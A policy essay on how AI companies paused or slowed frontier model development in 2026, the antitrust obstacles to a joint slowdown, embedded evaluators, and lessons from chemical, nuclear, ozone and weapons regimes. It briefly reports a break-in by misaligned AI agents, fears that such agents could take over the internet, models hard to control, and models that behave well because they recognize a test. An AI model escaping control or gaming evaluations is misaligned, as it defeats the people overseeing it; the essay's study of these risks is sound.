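Companies have also cut safety work to release models sooner. OpenAI tested GPT-4o for one week in 2024. In *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), the Financial Times reported that some testers of a later model, o3, had less than a week, whereas testers of GPT-4 had had six months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. This is partly a fair answer, because a computer can run thousands of tests overnight, but automation doesn't give outside experts more time to think of dangers that nobody has written a test for.

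OpenAI has since broadened its testing, which is partly why the Future of Life Institute ranked it first among AI companies for risk assessment in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face that same month.

The New York Times reported in September 2026 on safety warnings inside OpenAI. The company's staff had already let a suspicious test continue in the Hugging Face case. They may have had good reasons at the time, but an employee who can halt a test also has to be willing to interrupt colleagues' work over something that will probably prove harmless.

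On November 24, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to control in internal tests. Some employees thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

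Anthropic's reply shows a weakness in almost every delayed release. The company gives up sales, but it can still use the unreleased model to build the next one. Only the pauses in training, the restrictions on staff use and the 14-day wait directly limit this.

### Why did the companies slow down?

OpenAI has paused work more because of incidents than because of its promises. Right after the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped many research jobs in which models could run code or reach the internet. It did not conclude until August 7 that Astra might be Critical under its safety framework. Although that voluntary framework did not start the pause, it mattered afterward, because OpenAI applied its strictest security to Astra and extended its monitoring to more uses of the model.

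Staff and the government probably played a part too. OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns that delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company announced the delay the day before AI executives met President Trump to sign the White House Accord. The timing may be a coincidence. The Accord did not require companies to delay models, but an executive might not want to attend the signing just after releasing a model that the company's own safety staff distrusted.

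Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of willing restraint, because Amodei wrote that no incident had caused it. The company had already dropped its pledge to pause, so the pledge could not have required the delay either. But the company was under a lot of pressure. In the two weeks before the announcement, more than 1,000 people had signed a statement calling Anthropic unsafe, over 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters, and Axios had reported its employees' fears. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, and voters had just elected a Congress more likely to regulate AI.

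Anthropic also had commercial reasons to do some of this work. Its model weights are among its most valuable property, so it would want to protect them even if it didn't care about the public. Better filters might also prevent another government order like the one in June. The delay could still be sincere, but these motives make it harder to attribute to concern for humanity.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is more cautious. He writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act in ways that outsiders can't easily see. The cases from 2026 support Mowshowitz's view. Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos and delay its next model, but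 it released Fable 5 with a weakness that Amazon soon found, and withdrew it only when the government forced it to.

Still, the simplest model of the race does not predict these pauses. In the two-company game, each company does better by going fast, whatever its rival does, so neither would slow down alone. But OpenAI paused in August although Anthropic said it saw no need to, and Anthropic delayed its next model in November without waiting for a rival to do the same.

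One reason is that the game only lets a company be careful or fast, whereas a real company can postpone one training run for a few weeks without giving up the prize. Anthropic had more room to delay because OpenAI had lost 25 days of some of its most important training by October. The game also leaves out ordinary accidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which give even a selfish company good reason to stop and fix the problem.

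The pauses were also short compared with what safety may require. The longest training delay that either company has announced with a definite length is six weeks. Karnofsky thought Anthropic might have needed years to meet the security standard in its old policy, and Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

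## Can rival AI companies agree to slow down together?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused alone for days or weeks. A company would find a longer slowdown easier to accept if its rivals slowed down too. In the second half of the year, employees and then company heads called for some form of joint slowdown, but left most of the terms to be settled later.

### What did the companies endorse?

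*Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,171 employees signed in July, says that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for doing so, but does not yet ask anyone to slow down. Fortune found the wording careful and slightly vague, which may have helped to attract senior people. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that people had to coordinate a slowdown to survive.

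Altman was also becoming more open to a slowdown. After the Hugging Face break-in, he said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

On September 12, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a plan with three steps:

1. Each frontier AI company gives embedded evaluators lasting access to its work.
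2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

In 2023, Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research, and because of the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents, equally misaligned but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

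The heads of three rivals replied within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes all three. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), posted "Dario is right." Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the details needed work but "the direction is correct".

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman also called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. That was the only specific step any of the three accepted, and none of them said how fast AI development should go.

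### What would an agreement have to specify?

The companies would first have to choose what to limit. Each of the obvious choices leaves a way around it.

| What the companies limit | How an inspector could check it | How a company could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for research | Count chips and compare records of their use | Get more out of the same chips, or label research as customer service |
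| Large training runs | Examine data-center records | Split one run into several, or train existing models further |
| Release dates | Watch the market | Use the unreleased model inside the company |
| Use of AI in AI research | Read internal logs | Describe the work as ordinary programming |

An agreement to delay releases would be the easiest to check, but it wouldn't restrict work inside the companies. Postponing training runs may not slow progress much either, judging by Lifland's estimate for Anthropic's six-week delay.

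A fixed limit on computing power becomes less effective as methods improve. If researchers doubled the work they got from each chip every year, a company under a constant limit could do eight times as much after three years. Limiting the use of AI in AI research would address recursive self-improvement most directly, but the same model may both fix a customer's website and write training code, so inspectors would have to know the purpose of each job. A serious agreement would probably need to limit both computing power and the use of AI in AI research.

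The companies would also need a *trigger*, the event that starts the slowdown. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that uses tests for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other companies, which stop work on similar models. Work resumes after the danger has been investigated and the companies have met agreed safety standards. This bases the pause on evidence, but it gives every company a reason to test less rigorously, since one failure could stop them all. They could also argue about which models are similar. A fixed start date would avoid those arguments, but it might fall long before or after the danger appears.

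The length of a pause raises a similar problem. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause and got tens of thousands of signatures, but no company paused. If companies had paused, they could have spent the six months planning their next training runs and made up much of the lost time afterward. A pause that lasts until safeguards are adequate avoids this, but someone has to decide when they are adequate, and a company that is losing customers will want its safeguards approved quickly.

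The penalty for breaking an agreement to slow down has to outweigh the gain from cheating, even after allowing for the chance of getting away with it. If the other companies respond by racing again, they punish everyone else as well as the cheat. Each company could instead deposit money that it would forfeit by cheating. But a company that expects its next model to dominate every market might willingly give up even $50 billion, so detecting cheating early is more valuable than imposing a large fine afterward.

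### Why might a joint slowdown be illegal?

American antitrust law forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat some agreements as illegal *per se*, whatever their justification. Agreements to limit output usually fall into this group, because a shortage raises prices much as open price-fixing does. A joint pause is also an agreement to supply less, and Felstead thinks a court might treat it the same way.

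Safety may not be a good defense even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument as a "frontal assault" on the thinking behind the Sherman Act, the main antitrust law. Felstead sees some merit in the reply that AI is different because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on outsiders. But a company that relied on this argument could face years of lawsuits and have to pay three times the damage it caused.

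By September 21, nine days after Amodei's essay, four consumers had sued AI companies over an alleged slowdown pact, without waiting for a signed agreement. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that a coordinated slowdown could harm paying subscribers.

Felstead points out that firm commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but also create a legal risk because they help to prove that an agreement exists.

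| How a pause comes about | Does it bind rivals? | Antitrust risk in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone | No | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company hires the same auditor and promises to pause when any company's model fails | Partly | Moderate |
| The companies sign a pausing agreement | Yes | High |
| A law requires the pause | Yes | Little or none |

Even OpenAI's old promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful rival could become an illegal agreement if the rival accepted.

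European Union law is a little more flexible. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that limit "production, markets, technical development, or investment", a description that fits a joint slowdown. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the others. But the treaty permits some restrictive agreements if they bring progress that benefits consumers, restrict no more than necessary and leave enough competition. In 1999 the Commission used this exception to let washing machine manufacturers jointly stop making their least efficient models, partly because of the environmental benefit.

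AI companies could argue that a slowdown is more like the washing machine case than the diesel engine case, but antitrust officials may not be receptive. The Law360 headline *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* suggests that Europe's top antitrust official sees competition as one way to reduce risk. In the same report, a senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them.

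#### What can companies already do together?

Competitors can cooperate on much safety work without promising to slow down. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. Companies can also share testing methods. American law reduces the risk of joint research for companies that notify the authorities, who then pay only for actual damage if they lose an antitrust lawsuit. This protection does not cover agreements to restrict the sale of a product. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for cooperation than the debate suggests. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before working on safety.

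A company can ask the Justice Department whether it would sue over a particular plan, but the department can change its mind and customers can still sue. In December 2024, the department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They are now rewriting those guidelines, which dated from 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

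The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts in November whether AI companies needed more than this. Most of those quoted in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw some use for official guidance. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another thought the companies had shown that they would not control the danger themselves, and preferred regulation before release.

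#### What would an exemption need?

In July 2026, two Democrats and two Republicans introduced a bill that would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information about AI security risks or coordinate limited delays, according to PolicyRisk's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before acting together and prove that the exemption applied. Price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts would stay illegal, according to a one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026). The attorney general could ask a court to stop any abuse. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support legislation so that fear of antitrust lawsuits does not deter legitimate work.

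These are sensible protections, but the sponsors' main examples concern foreign adversaries that steal American models, turn them into weapons or copy their abilities by training on their answers. In a press release from Representative George Whitesides's office, they also mention "other frontier AI risks that pose a national security risk". A court might have to decide whether that phrase covers a company's fear of losing control of its own model. If Congress wants to permit a slowdown for that reason, it should name the danger in the law, set a time limit on each delay and require outsiders to confirm that the companies use the time for safety work.

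Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI in the annual defense bill. But an exemption would only permit companies to slow down together, and a company that expected to win the race would still have little reason to join.

### Can evaluators inside a company check what it does?

Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. He proposes giving them offices, badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how the company trains models and how the finished models behave. Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators.

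Amodei's precedent is bank supervision, in which government examiners sometimes work inside a bank alongside its staff. Karpf replies that banks accept these examiners only because the government requires them to and can impose heavy fines. Amodei partly agrees, since he wants governments to require evaluators at every frontier company. Until they do, a company that dislikes what its evaluators find can end the arrangement.

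Even with government backing, an AI evaluator who finds a serious danger would need the power to stop a training run, or a direct line to someone who has it. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had left 31 warnings unresolved. The supervisors had plenty of access but had not forced the bank to fix its problems quickly enough.

Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He keeps seeing ads for entry-level Anthropic jobs that pay around $400,000. If evaluators earn much less, the best ones may leave to work for the company they inspect. But if the company pays them as well as its own staff, they will have a lot to lose by criticizing it. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts before Enron collapsed. A levy on all frontier companies could pay for evaluators without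 letting each company choose its own, and a waiting period could stop evaluators from moving straight into jobs at the companies they inspect.

#### What would evaluators miss?

The AI testing organization METR supplies some of Anthropic's evaluators. SE Gyges, whom Karpf quotes, argues that METR has too few staff and isn't meaningfully independent, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. A law requiring companies to admit evaluators would protect the evaluators' authority, but they would still need enough staff and an independent source of pay.

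Even a sound judgment can go out of date quickly. Suppose an outside reviewer concludes that a company's models are safe, but mainly because they can't yet cause catastrophic harm, and takes three months to publish. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so by then the conclusion might not hold for the company's newest models.

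Embedded evaluators could shorten this delay, because they can watch a model during training instead of reviewing a report months later. They can also confirm dates, how computers were used and whether staff followed the rules. But they can't look inside a rival company that hasn't let them in, and they may not hear about plans that executives discuss in private. They also can't reliably tell a well-aligned model from one that behaves well because it recognizes a test. A joint agreement would therefore need evaluators in every company that signed, and they would have to report breaches without revealing trade secrets. They might tell the other companies only whether each had kept to the agreed limit.

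### Would a slowdown protect the public or the companies?

Some critics suspect AI companies of trying to form a cartel. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Law360 reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and an exemption (*FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

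Their suspicion is reasonable, since companies could save a lot of money on training while customers kept paying for old models. But a slowdown can benefit both the companies and the public. In the worked example, a year's delay costs society $1 trillion, which is worth paying if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than 0.0125 percentage points. The agreement could forbid the companies from discussing prices, and an outside body could end it if they stopped doing the promised safety work.

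Others worry that the leaders would lock in their position. Karpf thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, makes a similar complaint about Amodei's calls for regulation. Whether a limit protects the leaders depends largely on which companies it binds. Suppose one company's AI is at level 100, a smaller rival's is at 80, and both normally advance 10 levels a month. If both may advance only 2 levels a month, the gap stays at 20 levels. If the limit binds only the leader, the rival catches up in two and a half months.

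A leader that accepted the second rule would give up its lead for safety, which would answer much of the criticism. But several companies would then end up level with each other, and in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, companies cut the most precautions when the race is close.

Companies outside the agreement would limit how long its members could delay. Suppose the members are six months ahead of everyone else. If they stop completely, outsiders catch up in six months. If they continue at half speed, outsiders need 12 months, but by then the members have made six months of progress. Either way, the members have delayed themselves by six months. To gain the year or two that Amodei wants, they would need a longer lead or more members. Amodei accepts this limit for Chinese companies. The delay could be somewhat longer if outsiders depend on the leaders' published methods, or on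 training with the leaders' models, because outsiders would then slow down too.

#### What would Amodei put into law?

A law could bind every company in the country without asking rivals to make a deal. In November, Amodei published an early outline of federal legislation with five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks of their models.
2. They test the models and accept audits.
3. They admit embedded evaluators.
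4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
5. Rules govern the pace of frontier AI in general.

The first two extend what companies already do or what some states require. The last two would restrain a company in a race, but they would have to solve the same measurement and timing problems as a private agreement. They would largely remove the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its rivals. A regulator could also write the limit so that smaller companies can catch up, though the leading companies would no doubt lobby over the details.

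Amodei has become more willing to let states add their own rules. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that a federal law replace state rules on the safety matters it covered. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should primarily be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the federal law. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points, which make it harder to dismiss the plan as an attempt to escape stricter rules.

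President Trump's opposition is a larger obstacle. ABC News lists his pushback among the reasons a coordinated slowdown may fail, along with profit and foreign competition. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that his administration dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as an attempt to keep competitors out. David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", or control over the rules that govern them.

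Each company can legally accept that dare alone, and both have done so briefly. The administration has also held back individual products it considers dangerous. It suspended access to Anthropic's models in June and, according to Fortune, made OpenAI postpone the full release of GPT-5.6. But it has resisted a common limit on AI companies. Congress would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to put such a limit into law.

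## What happened when other industries were asked to give up a profitable danger?

Chemical and nuclear power companies began to police themselves after disasters damaged their industries' reputations. The chemical companies set no real penalties and did little to reduce pollution. The nuclear companies accepted inspections and grades while also answering to a strong regulator, and their reactors became much safer. Governments have also used treaties to end the production of ozone-depleting chemicals and to ban chemical and biological weapons, with very uneven results.

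### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's own polls found that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could do little to repair its reputation alone. In 1989 the US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care, a program that had begun in Canada, and required all its members to take part.

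The program listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Members had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but could arguably comply by using less office paper. They assessed their own progress every year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the rules, but it expelled none in the program's first decade.

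King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used federally required reports of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below what they estimated was normal for its size and type.

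Companies with dirtier plants than expected were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, and members improved no faster than non-members. In the simplest comparison members improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. So the study is better evidence that the program didn't help than that it did harm. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, which might have looked like a success for the program, but the non-members were the ones that improved faster after 1990 than before.

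A polluting company can have reasons to join its industry's self-regulation program. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, explains that the whole industry often suffers when one company fails to regulate itself. A company can therefore benefit from the better reputation that other companies' efforts create. If nobody checks members' conduct, membership can also make a bad company look like a good one.

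#### What did later studies find?

The 2000 study had weaknesses. Its stricter comparison depended on the few companies that joined or left partway through. It also relied partly on plants' own reports of how their output had changed. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a working paper by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, notes that a plant whose output fell by a fifth might report the figure as 0.8, 8 or 80.

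The hardest problem in measuring the program's effect is that companies choose whether to join. If the companies that join would have polluted more anyway, the program looks worse than it is. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) partly avoids this problem by looking at a company's other plants. If local pressure over a plant in New Jersey leads a company to join, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to its own pollution. Using data on 3,278 plants, the study found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the program. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across all the plants, so the increase offset nearly four years of progress.

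The same researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a much better result for accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they estimated that the program prevented about three serious accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69%. I would treat that estimate with caution. Members had more accidents than non-members, 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12. The estimate implies that members would have had 4.31 without the program, nearly four times the non-members' rate. A different method, comparing members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

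If the program did prevent accidents but not pollution, money is probably the reason. An explosion hurts a company's own workers and raises its insurance and legal costs, and managers can often make one less likely by being more careful. Cutting pollution usually means buying new equipment, and much of the benefit goes to other people. The risk of extinction is like pollution in this respect.

From 2005, members had to let outside certifiers check them, as King and Lenox had suggested. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) covered 821 plants and found no discernible effect on emissions. Both studies could have missed a small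 benefit. Still, the results are discouraging for the White House Accord, which also relies on outside auditors and sets no penalty. A certifier can confirm that a company has a system for managing its waste without requiring it to produce less waste.

Responsible Care had one condition in its favor, which was that an accident at one company hurt the others too. But it had many companies to organize, most of them never joined, and it had no way to penalize them. Members' emissions appeared in government data, but the program set no limits to compare them with.

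### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the accident threatened the future of every nuclear power company in the country. A presidential commission told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", and that December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO since then, and there are now 22 such companies.

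The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling and described how its inspections worked around 2010. Every two years, a team of about 20 people inspected each plant. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that inspection only. They spent two weeks at the plant and several more on preparation and review. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies and judged whether the plant was excellent, a higher standard than obeying the law.

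INPO then graded the plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all the companies in a private room and showed them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A plant that got a 5 had to shut down, though INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s.

INPO has no legal authority, but a bad grade has consequences outside that room.

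- **Insurance.** The companies' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, receives INPO's reports, and the results affect the premiums that members pay.
- **The regulator.** If a company breaks federal rules and doesn't report it, INPO makes sure that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finds out. King and Lenox write that INPO twice showed the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.
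- **The company's own board.** INPO can take a complaint over the chief executive's head to the board and, as a last resort, suspend the company's membership.

INPO gained this power over time. According to slides published by the think tank CSIS, some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and senior executives responded by giving it more authority.

#### Did INPO make reactors safer?

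In *Hostages of Each Other*, the main scholarly account of INPO, Rees judges it a surprising success. No American commercial reactor has melted down since 1979. In its chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), INPO reports that workers' radiation exposure and accident rates are close to their lowest ever, and that the median plant can produce more than 93% of its maximum output. INPO also admits setbacks, such as a rise in emergency reactor shutdowns in late 2023 and early 2024.

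It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Every company belongs, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did for chemicals. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and companies had good commercial reasons to improve, because a reactor shut down for repairs sells no electricity. INPO probably deserves a good share of the credit, but its record doesn't show what the same inspections would achieve if safety reduced profits.

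Inspectors also missed serious problems. In 1984 an NRC team examined how managers ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but didn't notice that the system supplying water to the steam generators was close to failing. The system failed the next year, and in response the NRC began inspecting equipment as well as management. In 2002 workers at the same plant found that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage. AI auditors could make the same mistake if they study a company's procedures and neglect the model.

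The most common complaint about INPO is its secrecy. INPO argues that staff speak more frankly to inspectors if the public never sees the report, which is plausible. But *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (GAO, 1991), a report by Congress's audit office, found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately, so the public may not have known of the problem. The NRC had also cut back one kind of inspection in 1982 because INPO was doing something similar.

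Critics thought the NRC was too lenient in general. The watchdog group POGO complained in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) that since 1984 the NRC had closed 33 of 62 high-priority safety issues without requiring companies to do anything. That number alone doesn't show the NRC was wrong, because some of the issues may have turned out to be minor.

Even a lenient regulator may be much better than none. The Deepwater Horizon commission cites a voluntary program, begun in 2004, in which the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks. The banks badly underestimated the danger from falling house prices, and in 2008 the agency's chairman ended the program, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

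#### Why was it easier for nuclear companies?

INPO had few members, and they depended heavily on one another. Under American law, if the damage from an accident exceeds the first layer of insurance, the owner of every reactor must contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. Each company therefore has a direct financial interest in how the others train their staff.

The nuclear companies also barely competed. In 1979 most American electricity companies were local monopolies whose prices the states controlled, so a company lost nothing by teaching another how to run a plant. King and Lenox attribute INPO's success partly to this weak competition, along with the small number of companies and the NRC's power to punish. AI companies would be much less willing to lend engineers to inspect a rival's unreleased model, or to let a rival's engineers inspect theirs.

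New companies could weaken the nuclear arrangement too. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), an INPO executive says INPO has had little communication with some developers of new reactors, many of whom are working on very small reactors. Unlike the established operators, these developers haven't spent 45 years learning that one company's accident can ruin the others.

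### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once cooled most refrigerators and propelled the contents of most spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they harmed health by depleting ozone. The promise, which resembles an AI company's pause pledge, didn't say who would judge the evidence.

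For the next decade DuPont argued that the evidence was too weak. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. DuPont looked for substitutes but largely gave up around 1980, when further rules seemed unlikely. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1986 DuPont endorsed an international limit. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialized countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

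Even then, DuPont didn't think its promise applied. Early in March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not yet call for dramatic cuts. Less than three weeks later, after a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was thinning over much of the Northern Hemisphere too, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company expected to profit from the replacements, which sold for several times the price. This partly explains why DuPont supported the treaty. But DuPont had dropped its research on substitutes when it expected no regulation, because nobody would pay more for a substitute while CFCs were cheap and legal. The prospect of a limit helped to create the substitute, which then made a stricter limit acceptable.

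The treaty also made it costly to stay outside. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members, and later could not sell to them either. They also restricted imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. This gave South Korea, which exported many such products, a strong reason to join, and it did so in 1992. Poorer countries got ten extra years and a fund to help them pay for the change. Governments tightened the limits several times, and eventually every country joined. Production and use of the controlled chemicals have fallen by about 98% since 1990.

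Cheating has been rare and hard to hide, because CFCs mix into the air, where anyone can measure them without permission to enter a factory. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. The next year others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The authorities there cracked down, and emissions fell again.

The Montreal Protocol is the best example of companies giving up a profitable danger, and nearly all the conditions favored it. Few companies made CFCs, they had a substitute to sell, countries that stayed out of the treaty faced penalties, and violations were detectable in the atmosphere.

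### Two weapons treaties, one with inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. Both ban an entire class of weapon, but only the chemical treaty has inspectors. Both also have to account for ordinary companies that use much the same materials and equipment to make harmless products.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects declared military sites and private chemical plants. Companies that make or use certain chemicals must report them, and inspectors visit to check the reports. About 5,000 industrial sites are open to inspection, and the organization visits roughly 240 in a normal year. At that rate the average site would wait about 20 years for a visit, though inspectors go to the most sensitive ones much more often. A government can also demand a surprise inspection almost anywhere in another member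 country, but no government did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which also ran Responsible Care, advised the negotiators, and some companies let them rehearse inspections in their plants. In return, the industry got rules to protect its trade secrets. Companies had little to lose because hardly any of their income came from weapons, and they didn't want the public to associate them with poison gas. The treaty also restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that stay out, and in 1997 the association warned that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the Senate refused to ratify it.

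By July 2023 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared chemical weapons, more than 72,000 tonnes. The treaty has worked less well against governments determined to cheat. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and investigators later found that its air force had kept using chemical weapons. In 2021 the other members imposed a mild penalty, suspending some of Syria's rights, including its vote.

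#### The secret Soviet program

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty and was one of its three depositary governments. Around the time it ratified the treaty, it was setting up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that secretly developed biological weapons. The wider program eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

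In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it, and the Soviet biological weapons program continued for more than a decade. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 revealed its scale, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. Even a deadly accident may not expose a treaty violation if the violator controls the evidence.

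Governments later tried to add inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. It argued that inspections would miss cheats while exposing commercial and military secrets. American drug companies had also resisted routine visits. The first objection has some force, because the same tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and a laboratory can destroy the evidence in hours. As for the second, chemical plants also have secrets, but their owners agreed to inspection rules they found acceptable.

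The Biological Weapons Convention had almost none of the conditions for success. It confirmed the United States' decision to give up its program, but President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969. He and his advisers thought the weapons had little military value. Governments that valued them more could cheat with little risk.

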